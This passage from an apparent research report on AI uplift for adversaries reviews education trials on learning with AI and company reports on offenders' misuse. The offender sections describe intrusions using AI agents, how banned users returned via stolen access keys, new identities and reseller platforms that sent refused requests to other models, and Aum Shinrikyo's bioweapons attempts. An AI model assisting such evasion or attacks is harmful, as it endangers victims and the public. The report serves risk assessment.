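The Los Alamos pilot, which gave ten novices a three-day procedure, is too small to settle the argument, but it shows at which stage a model can help. On the first attempt, four of the five novices without ChatGPT and all five with it passed the first day. On the second day, only one of the remaining four passed without it, and three of five passed with it. Everyone who reached the third day passed, so nearly all of the difference between the groups came from the second day.

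The pilot had the opposite problem from the eight-week trial: most people without AI eventually finished, which left little room for AI to improve the completion rate. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends a task that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. Hong and colleagues had such a task, but almost nobody in the AI arm could complete it either. A task that is hard without AI and manageable with it would be better, but researchers can't know which tasks those are until they have run the trial.

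The Los Alamos researchers also doubt that uplift trials should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much. They would rather record in detail how participants use the model and where they fail. The reanalysis of the cloning task supports this approach. Judging by the success rates alone, novices seemed to lack manual skill, and only the notebooks and transcripts showed how many had followed bad advice. Some participants in the pilot also complained that ChatGPT's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work, which a success rate wouldn't reveal.

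Automation could make part of the dispute irrelevant. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. The user needs much less practical skill because the skill is built into the system. People still set up the laboratory, prepared the materials and fixed some breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. Turner notes that the study doesn't show novices could do dangerous work this way. But an adversary with access to such a system could skip some of the practice that the novices in Cambridge needed eight weeks for.

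## Whether AI teaches people or only answers for them

The uplift trials described so far can't show whether months with an AI model make people more skilled, because none of them tested participants after taking the model away. Education researchers have run that kind of test many times since 2023, mostly on students learning ordinary subjects. In some trials, people who had practised with AI did worse than people who had practised alone. In others, they gained about as much as they would from good human tutoring. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether the learner or the AI did the thinking during practice.

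These researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. A gain of 0.3 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to above about 62% of it.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey, over four sessions. Some students had no AI, some had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, and those with the tutor did 127% better.

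Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, which had practised without AI, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. An uplift trial would have measured only the practice problems, on which both AI groups did much better than the control group.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults with professional skills. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two small jobs, and half of them could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution on request. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where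 Tamkin works. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails.

The programmers who used the assistant learned less, and it helped their work only a little. All 26 of them finished both jobs, compared with 22 of the 26 without it, but they weren't significantly faster on average. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, in which about ten minutes of AI help was enough to make people give up more often and perform worse without it. In the first experiment, some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved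 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That gap is probably too large, because Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant helped weak participants in the AI arm pass that filter. In the second experiment, they screened people with a test before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 76% against 89%, and people who had used AI skipped more questions.

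People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so most of the drop probably reflects lower effort. Participants earned about three dollars whether their answers were right or wrong. An adversary with a strong motive might not give up so easily. The experiments also don't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, describes a trial with 120 students. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) studied a university course on mathematical proofs and found that students who got an AI support system earlier did better on homework while they had it. On the next midterm, taken without AI, they averaged 70 points and the students still waiting for access averaged 72, a difference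 that chance could easily explain.

Researchers also examined 3.2 million interactions from several years of ordinary use of an online learning platform, without random assignment. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI can solve, and their results fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones. FutureEd, an education research centre, quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, who worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science.

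### Trials in which people learned more

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 194 Harvard physics students each took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving, in consecutive weeks of autumn 2023. It reports that students learned more with the tutor, by 0.73 to 1.3 SD depending on the method of estimation. This is a very large effect, especially since the comparison was with good teaching. But the researchers had built the tutor with care. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class and told it to have students try each problem before it revealed the answer. Each student also had only one lesson with it, so the trial provides little evidence about learning over months.

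*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-week World Bank trial that invited 15-year-olds at nine schools in Benin City, Nigeria, to after-school English sessions. Pairs of students shared a computer with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The average student attended 72% of the twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied the opening prompt for each session and kept the students on task. On a pencil-and-paper test at the end, students offered the sessions scored 0.31 SD higher than the control group. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

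The control group got no extra sessions, so part of the gain may come from 18 more hours of English rather than from the AI. Also, 36% of the students offered the sessions and 50% of the others dropped out before the test. De Simone and colleagues estimated how much these dropouts could have distorted the result and still found a gain.

Each extra day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.031 SD, and they saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. They extrapolated that a student who attended two sessions a week for a 36-week school year would gain 72 × 0.031, or about 2.2 SD, which would put an average student ahead of nearly 99% of the control group. This prediction covers six times as many sessions as anyone attended, so it is close to a guess.

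The newest large trial suggests that gains don't accumulate that fast. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as coaches that answered with questions, practice tutors and simulated business clients. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. On exams taken without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, students with the tools scored 0.32 SD higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

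A full term at American universities produced about the same gain as six weeks in Benin City. The students, subjects and tests were too different for a strict comparison, but it looks unlikely that gains would grow at a constant rate over a whole year. Li and colleagues' trial is also the best evidence that the benefit of well-designed AI can last through a term, though the interval around its estimate is wide and it can't show which tools worked. Instructors reported that some students used the tools a lot and others only once. One instructor changed the prompt several times, but the chatbot kept giving away the answers.

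A teacher's planning went into all of these tools. An adversary would more likely start with an ordinary chatbot, as students did in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In that trial, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Students who could use ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, on a baseline of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, or 0.27 SD. Cheating was more common in the AI group and could account for about a third of the initial gain.

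Two smaller pieces of evidence also suggest that people can learn from AI. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 SD for British pupils who used an AI platform to revise for the science exams they take at 16, although 31% of those who started the trial never took the final test. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on practice versions of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. The researchers excluded people who made little effort or kept switching browser tabs, so the result applies to learners who were trying, who are a better stand-in for a determined adversary than the online volunteers paid three dollars to do fractions.

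| Trial | Learners | Time with AI | Final test | Result compared with the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | nearly 1,000 across all arms | 4 sessions | exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor version | same trial | 4 sessions | exam without AI | no detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | up to 35 minutes | quiz without AI | 50% against 67% |
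| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults | about 10 minutes | 3 problems without AI | 71% against 77% |
| *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* | 153 students | part of a course | midterm without AI | 70 against 72 points, not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 students | up to 35 minutes | test without AI, a week later | 0.27 SD higher |
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 students | one lesson | short test on the lesson | 0.73 to 1.3 SD higher |
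| De Simone and colleagues | 759 students tested | up to 18 hours over 6 weeks | paper test without AI | 0.31 SD higher |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students | up to one term | exams without AI | 0.32 SD higher |

Contractor and Reyes also pooled their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. Fan cites larger averages, including 0.42 SD for AI in maths education, but the paper that figure comes from warns that studies with disappointing results often go unpublished.

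The time model from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of what such gains would mean for a long project. If an SD in test scores corresponded exactly to an SD in working speed, which is a strong assumption, a gain of 0.3 SD would make someone 1.35 times as fast. In the model, half of people without AI succeed within 1,000 hours. A 0.3 SD gain would raise that share to 62%, and a loss like the one in the Turkish trial, which Contractor and Reyes put at 0.19 SD, would lower it to 42%. Both effects are much smaller than the doubling of speed that the model assumes for people who have AI available.

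### Why ready answers get in the way

Learning researchers distinguish how well people perform during practice from how much they retain afterwards. Practice that feels hard often teaches more than practice that goes smoothly, an effect psychologists call "desirable difficulty". To solve a problem alone, a learner has to recall what they know, try something, see that it's wrong and work out why. Each of these steps strengthens the skill, and a chatbot that supplies the solution removes them all. Fan argues that the effort is part of how skill forms, so a tool that removes the effort by default also removes the learning.

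In the programming trial, Shen and Tamkin found that people without the AI assistant ran into more errors and fixed them on their own, which probably explains why they did much better on the debugging questions. The researchers also watched recordings of the people who had AI and sorted them into six groups by how they used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
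|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

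The last row matters most for a persistent adversary, since somebody with months to spare would describe failures to a model and ask what went wrong. In this trial, the people who did this most took the longest and remembered the least, because the assistant did the diagnosis. There were only four of them, though, and they may have relied on the assistant because they were struggling.

Other trials found the same split between people who had AI do the work and people who used it for help. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of AI users reported that they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control arm. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and separated students who used ChatGPT for explanations from students who had it do the writing. Students who had it do the writing produced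 essays that were 0.54 SD better while they had AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later when they wrote alone. The test scores of students who used it for explanations held up better.

In all three cases people chose how to use the AI, so perhaps the better learners chose better habits. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned people to get hints or answers. *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, an article from the American think tank AEI, describes a five-month trial that also varied how students practiced. More than 700 high school students had the same lectures and AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed series of problems, while an algorithm chose problems of suitable difficulty for the rest, who scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

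Making learners struggle more isn't always better. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which novices who got only prompts to reflect on their work often ignored them. Students whose AI feedback told them directly what to change had about three times the odds of revising, and a mixture of both worked best. A beginner with no teacher needs some answers, but they become a problem when they replace the beginner's own attempts.

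Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which reliance on AI could reinforce itself. People who are used to getting a solution in seconds may find ordinary effort slow and unpleasant, so they ask again. They also get less chance to discover what they can do alone, which makes giving up more tempting. If this builds up over months, an adversary could end up less persistent than someone who never had a chatbot, but nobody has measured whether this happens.

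### Who learns from AI

People who already know more seem to learn more from AI. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students in the lowest quarter by past grades or entrance exam scores gained only about 0.05 SD, while those in the third quarter gained the most, 0.40 SD. Students in Nigeria with better earlier exam results also gained more.

Uplift from answers, by contrast, tends to be largest for the least experienced people, as in the workplace studies of call centres, consulting, legal work and writing that Shen and Tamkin summarise. If both patterns hold for hazardous work, a novice with a chatbot would gain a lot quickly and then improve slowly, while someone with relevant training would gain less at first but keep improving. A short trial would then capture much of what novices can gain, but a smaller share of what trained people can.

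There is little evidence for this. Both trials in which better-prepared people learned more enrolled students, and the students in the lowest quarter at an American college are hardly novices in the sense used in biology trials.

### An adversary keeps the model

Education researchers take the AI away because they want to know what students can do in an exam or without a computer, but adversaries don't have to work without it. If the plain chatbot in the Turkish study had been available during the final test, the students who relied on it might well have done better than everybody else. Someone who has learned nothing in six months but still has a good model may be more dangerous than a slightly more skilled person without one, in which case unassisted tests would rank the two in the wrong order.

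Almost none of the education trials compare people who still have the model after months of use with people who never had it. They measure how people perform with the model early, during practice, and how they perform without it later.

An adversary's skill still matters when the model makes mistakes. Suppose a project has ten steps and the adversary gets one attempt at each. The model's advice is right on 80% of steps, and the adversary notices and corrects 20% of its mistakes. The chance of getting through a step is then 80% + 20% × 20% = 84%, and the chance of getting through all ten is 0.84^10, or 17%. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how the chance of completing the project changes with the quality of the model and the skill of the adversary.

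| Model's advice is right | User corrects 10% of its mistakes | User corrects 20% | User corrects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 14% | 17% | 35% |
| 95% of the time | 63% | 66% | 78% |
| 98% of the time | 83% | 85% | 90% |

Suppose a short trial measures people in the middle column. An adversary who spends months learning to judge the advice moves to the right, and one who comes to trust the model blindly moves to the left. With the weakest model in the table, learning doubles the chance of success, so the short trial would show only half the adversary's later chance. With the best model, learning raises the chance from 85% to 90%, so the short trial would come close to the later figure. Blind trust lowers the chance by three points or less in every row.

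This suggests that learning adds most when the model is good enough to be worth following but wrong often enough to need checking. The models in the eight-week laboratory trial, where novices acted on bad advice about cloning, were in that range for at least some tasks. It also makes the debugging result in Shen and Tamkin's trial more worrying for the adversary than for anyone else, because the skill that suffered most, finding out why something failed, is the one needed to catch a model's mistakes.

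The problem of ready answers applies only partly to hands-on work. A chatbot can write a student's essay, but it can't do bench work for a learner, who has to practise with or without a model. The model could still make practice less instructive by removing the need to work out what went wrong. Successful AI users in the eight-week trial needed fewer attempts, so they also had fewer mistakes to learn from.

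### What classrooms leave out

Classroom results are a poor guide to the size of the effect on an adversary, which could be larger for some reasons and smaller for others.

The best results come from tools designed by a teacher or researcher. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial by Google and the tutoring company Eedi with 165 pupils, in which a human tutor checked the AI's replies and could edit them before sending them. An adversary would have no such supervisor or syllabus. But the AI tutors worked largely because of instructions given to the model, and Fan points out that any developer could add these to an existing chatbot. A user can also ask a chatbot to withhold the answer. An adversary who knows about this research could copy the tutor version in an afternoon.

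Students in the control arms usually still had lessons, books and classmates, whereas most adversaries couldn't hire a human tutor for a hazardous subject without attracting attention. If an AI tutor is about as good as a human one, as the GRE study found, it could give adversaries tutoring they couldn't otherwise get, and they could gain more from it than any school trial would show. The model's refusals would limit this for the hazardous parts of a subject, though presumably not for the basic science.

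Students sometimes use AI to avoid work they don't care about. Adversaries care about the outcome, so they might put in more effort than students. They might also delegate more, because learning is only a means to their end and they have no exam to prepare for. Contractor and Reyes found that AI left study time unchanged in their laboratory, where students had little else to do, and they warn that people who use it to save time in other settings may learn less overall.

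A maths problem has a known answer, so a student finds out within minutes whether theirs is right. In a long project, the first sign of a mistake may come weeks later and have several possible causes. That makes it much harder to learn from errors, with or without AI. But an adversary whose materials don't work will eventually find out, whereas a student can hand in a chatbot's essay and never notice that they've learned nothing.

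Apart from the programmers and the online volunteers, nearly all the participants were students learning maths, English, physics or business subjects, and their final tests were on paper or a screen. None of the trials that included a group with no AI at all measured manual skill. Few lasted longer than a term. The trials used models from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Newer models may explain things better, or may be so reliable that people stop checking their answers.

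### When agents do the work

AI agents further weaken the link between practice and results. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents than from a chatbot, because asking a chatbot a good question at least makes the user think about the problem. They didn't test this, as their participants used a chat assistant. The four participants who handed everything to the assistant finished fastest.

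Whether an adversary learns from AI may hardly matter. If an agent can write the software, search the literature and plan the next step better than the user, learning to do those things adds little. Zhang and colleagues' trial, in which the models often did better without the novices, is some evidence of this. The robot experiment shows how quickly a skill can become unnecessary. Someone who spent the ten months between its two tests learning to control the robot with Claude's help would have gained a skill that the newer model could manage without them.

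When an agent can do a task from start to finish, months of study add almost nothing, so a one-day trial could measure most of the long-run success rate, provided that participants know how to use the agent and have enough time to let it run. The gap between short trials and long projects then comes mostly from work the agent can't do from start to finish, such as physical steps, obtaining materials and noticing when the agent has gone wrong. Classroom trials also give the least guidance about this work.

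## What offenders have done with AI over weeks and months

People who spend months preparing a real crime face problems that don't come up in a classroom. Researchers, companies and government agencies have described some of these people in detail. Their cases give some idea of whether long use of AI makes people more skilled or more dependent on it, though they aren't experiments and most of those involving AI are about hacking.

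### A cult with money, scientists and no AI

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, ran the largest known biological weapons programme outside a government. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, summarises its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

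The cult began making biological weapons in 1990, stopped later that year, resumed in 1992 and was still trying in 1993. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult released tonnes of material at sites in and around Tokyo, but apparently nobody fell ill.

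More time didn't help much, partly because the cult ignored its own results. Mice exposed to one product stayed healthy, and so did a member who fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but the cult released the product anyway. Bleek thinks the members probably never had a dangerous organism, and that they would have failed at several later steps if they had.

The same cult succeeded with chemical weapons, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. At the launch of the 2011 study, Danzig explained that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The quotation comes from *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news item from the study's publisher,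 the Center for a New American Security. The head of the biological programme, a virologist, lacked this tacit knowledge, since virologists don't necessarily know how to work with bacteria.

Aum's failure suggests that the success rate without AI can stay close to zero for years in biology. The risk ratio would then not shrink towards 1 within a few months, whereas it does in the time model for a project that half of all novices finish within 1,000 hours. But Aum was a single, very strange group, and Breivik, working alone, did build a bomb. The success rate without AI probably depends more on the type of weapon than on the time available.

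An AI model might have filled some of the gaps in the cult's knowledge, though it's less clear that this would have changed the outcome. Members could have learned from a chatbot that a product that leaves mice healthy isn't worth releasing, but anyone in the group with a science degree could have told them the same thing.

### Criminals who couldn't do without the model

Three company reports describe offenders who used AI over weeks or months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cover people whose accounts the company closed. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes an intruder whose files AWS investigators found on the open internet. The table summarises eight of the cases, with a dash where the company gives no information.

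| Who | How long | Earlier skill | What AI supplied | Where they got stuck | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in the UK | from January 2025 or earlier | apparently low | nearly all the difficult code | fixing faults without AI | Anthropic, 2025 |
| North Korean remote workers | – | apparently low | code, debugging, interview answers, English messages | basic tasks without AI | Anthropic, 2025 |
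| Chinese-speaking intruder in Vietnamese networks | 9 months | high | tools, analysis and advice | – | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Russian-speaking intruder, after money | 38 days | low to medium | plans, tools and commands | anything that differed from the plan | AWS |
| French-speaking hacktivist | about a month | – | tools, debugging and much of the searching | up to 28 of 42 targets | Anthropic, 2026 |
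| Chinese-speaking group with two students | – | computing courses, one internship in security | search for software flaws, intrusions | – | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Weapons engineers in Yemen | – | already knew the hardware | guidance software | a failed field test | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Scientist studying a dangerous virus | several weeks | professional | study planning, data analysis, editing | safeguards on the stronger models | Anthropic, 2026 |

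The first case is the clearest example of a product improving without any apparent improvement in its maker's skills. The seller offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, on criminal forums in packages costing $400 to $1,200, and over time added more advanced features by asking Claude for them. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written or repaired the difficult parts alone, and described the competence as "outsourced rather than acquired". Anthropic doesn't report how many buyers or victims there were, so it's hard to know how well the ransomware worked in practice.

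North Korean workers took remote programming jobs under false identities and sent their wages home to the regime. The scheme is older than chatbots, but according to Anthropic (2025), workers used to need years of specialised training, which limited how many the regime could send. The newer workers seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without help. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like work for a current job, and another 10% was preparation for interviews. Anthropic illustrated the gaps in their knowledge with made-up questions resembling the real ones, including how to use Outlook and what a smiley typed in punctuation marks means.

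If this description is right, the workers performed well enough with the model to earn a salary but could do almost nothing without it. This uplift comes from the model's answers and lasts as long as the person has the model. A short trial could measure most of it, because the workers needed the model's help more than months of practice.

Chat records, however, show dependence much more readily than learning. A worker who had picked up programming on the job would ask fewer basic questions and would look to investigators like any other programmer. Experienced programmers also ask simple questions, and nobody tested the workers without the model.

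The intruder whom AWS investigated got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step. The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to write the plans and tools, and the plans included time estimates and expected success rates. The intruder could follow the plans but couldn't debug a failed attempt or adapt when a network differed from what the plan assumed. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who had used an assistant also did worst at debugging.

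When a target was well defended, the intruder moved on to an easier one. AWS takes this as evidence that AI had added efficiency and scale but no deeper skill. That's probably true, but moving on was also the sensible choice for someone who wanted money and had thousands of easy targets. We can't infer from it what the same person could have learned by spending five weeks on a single network. An adversary with one particular goal, such as a specific weapon, can't switch to an easier target and will fail without learning to overcome the obstacles.

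### Faster and cheaper attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees a similar pattern across many attackers. Its November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combined freely available agent software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people without them, and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were also easy to detect, though the agency warns that later ones may not be.

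These attackers got their uplift by downloading a tool, so someone who downloaded it in September could attack that same September, without months of study. Anthropic reports the same pattern among a loose group of data thieves in 2026, who gave agents general instructions and often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. One of their attacks went from first access to bulk theft in a few hours. For crimes like this, a one-day trial with the best available agent would probably miss little of the uplift.

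The limits of these attacks may not last. In early November, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise. In December it published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

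### What builds up over months

Some of the offenders in Anthropic's 2026 cases were capable users. One hacktivist, working alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 political organisations, media outlets and related companies, and ran the campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. With Claude's help, this person turned a previously undocumented software flaw into a working attack within one session, and built a search engine that exposed members of a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as a sign that AI is turning low-level activists into serious threats. But it doesn't say what this person could do beforehand, so we can't tell how much of the skill came from AI.

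The group with two students worked more like a small company. Both were studying computing at a Chinese university, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The group's agents looked for software flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. The group also saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and the agents added their findings to its notes.

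These offenders were therefore building up files as well as skills. Months of AI use can leave someone with tested instructions, working tools and a record of what failed, which would make them more effective with the same model even if they had learned nothing. Participants in an uplift trial usually start with none of this and have 16 hours to build it. This is another reason short trials might understate what a persistent adversary can do, and it fits Righetti's suggestion that people may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

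Nobody appears to have measured how much such a store of files helps, and it loses some of its value once others can download an equivalent. Anthropic observes that public attack software now gives anyone much of the structure that earlier groups had to build. A newcomer could use that software to skip part of the preparation, and so could a trial participant if the researchers supplied it.

The weapons engineers in Yemen come closest to the patient adversary who tries something, fails and asks why. They were developing several rockets and missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. One copy of the model wrote code, another did research and a third checked the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The engineers test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, they asked Claude to help them find out what had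 gone wrong.

It isn't known whether the answer was right or whether a second test followed. The company closed the accounts, but the engineers had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. A test of unassisted performance would miss this part of the uplift if participants had to start without the tools they had built with AI.

Most of the people in the table who pursued difficult goals for a long time and made progress already had relevant skills. The engineers knew the hardware, the students were trained in computing, and someone with broad expertise carried out the nine-month campaign in Vietnam. This is consistent with the finding in the education trials that better-prepared people learn more from AI, but it could also mean only that skilled people choose harder goals.

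### Biology and chemistry

There are far fewer cases from biology. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. It then described five cases, two of them about toxins and venoms, which lie on the border between biology and chemistry. All five involved working scientists, not novices who had studied with a chatbot for months, and the company doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

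In the longest use it describes, the scientist in the last row of the table exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus that could become more dangerous to people. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical" and says the work was at a very early stage. Anthropic's safeguards had kept this person off the stronger models, so all the messages went to two older, weaker ones. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had the newer Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on a different group of viruses, including the hypothesis and study design, in about an hour.

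These two people wanted different things, so the cases aren't a fair comparison. But hours spent with a chatbot are a poor measure of how much it helped someone. The model version and its safeguards probably mattered more than time spent. If so, a trial that gives everyone a strong model without safeguards for two days could show more uplift than some real users get in several weeks.

The absence of novices from the five cases is only weak evidence that no novices are trying. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new. A beginner working through an ordinary biology course would look like a student and be unlikely to trigger safeguards until late in the project. Suppose 100 people were trying to learn dangerous biology from chatbots, and a company noticed one in twenty and published one in five of the cases it noticed. The expected number of published cases would be one, with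 a 37% chance of none. With 1,000 people, the expected number would be ten, and seeing none would be very surprising. These rates are invented, but they show that a lack of published cases can be evidence against large numbers of such people while doing little to rule out a few dozen.

The five cases are more informative about professionals working for states. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have been used to cause harm. Such users add months of AI help to years of training, a combination that trials with novices don't test.

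### How far to trust the reports

Company reports have no control group. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm AI caused than would have happened without it, but can't observe what the same people would have done without AI. AWS likewise has no comparison for its estimate that the intruder's campaign would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. These estimates come from experienced investigators and may well be right, but experienced people also forecast that AI would speed up the programmers in the METR trial, and they were wrong.

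The reports also cover only people who were caught, and this can bias them in either direction. AWS could study its intruder closely because the plans, passwords and stolen data were unencrypted on a public server. Someone who had learned to hide better would be missing from the record, so offenders probably look less skilled in these reports than they are on average. But companies write about striking cases, and rarely about people who asked a chatbot for help with a crime, got nowhere and gave up. Leaving those people out makes AI look more useful to criminals than it is.

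The companies have commercial interests too. A report about closed accounts shows a developer's safeguards at work and also advertises how capable its models are. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue that developers should give strong biological capabilities only to vetted users, and AWS ends its account by recommending its own security products. These interests don't make the facts wrong. Anthropic saw conversations with its own model, while AWS saw files from an intruder who used several models. The NCSC, which has no AI model to sell, also found attacks that were faster and cheaper but relied on familiar weaknesses. Agreement across these different sources makes the general pattern fairly credible, but the judgements about what individual offenders had learned rest on much less evidence.

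### The cost of taking months

A long project gives an adversary more time to learn, but also more time to give up, run out of money or attract attention. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of Aum Shinrikyo's leaders for land fraud. The police didn't know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. According to Bleek, the biological work resumed only in 1992.

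Secrecy also made the work harder. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that someone might trace a purchase, which may be part of why it never had suitable organisms. But the cult wasn't stopped when it did attract attention. Neighbours later complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the underground attack in 1995.

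Commercial AI models add another way to be noticed, because the developer can read the conversations. Anthropic closed the accounts of the people in its reports and in many cases passed information to the authorities. But a ban often delays a determined user by only a few days. After Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new identities. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to other models. Stolen access keys are another way around bans, and some of the data thieves used one victim's key for about three weeks. Avoiding detection may therefore reduce the quality of the AI help an adversary gets more than it slows the adversary down, as it did for the scientist who had to use weaker models.

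There is little data on how many people give up. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants missed more than four of the 39 sessions, even though they were paid. An adversary has to pay for a laboratory and materials, and may have nobody to encourage them. Motivation could outweigh these obstacles, and leaving a group can be dangerous. Aum killed a member who tried to leave, and Bleek notes that members who had taken part in earlier crimes found it hard to get out.

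Adding a risk of stopping to the time model gives a rough estimate of how that risk affects uplift. Suppose that every project, with or without AI, has an 8% chance each month of ending because the person gives up or the police step in. This risk lowers the success rate after six months of full-time work from 50% to 39% without AI and from 76% to 62% with it. The difference shrinks from 26 percentage points to 23, but the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.6 because people who finish sooner face the risk for less time. After two years, 56% have succeeded without AI and 72% with it, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 points if there were no risk of stopping.

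Dropout and detection make long projects less likely to succeed, but they don't necessarily make AI less important to those projects. Saving time matters more when each extra month brings another chance of quitting or being caught, and people without AI no longer catch up. This result depends on whether using a model itself raises the risk of being stopped. If it doubled the monthly risk to 16%, the success rate with AI after six months would be 51%, and the advantage over people without AI would be about half as large.

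## Running and reading trials with long learning in mind

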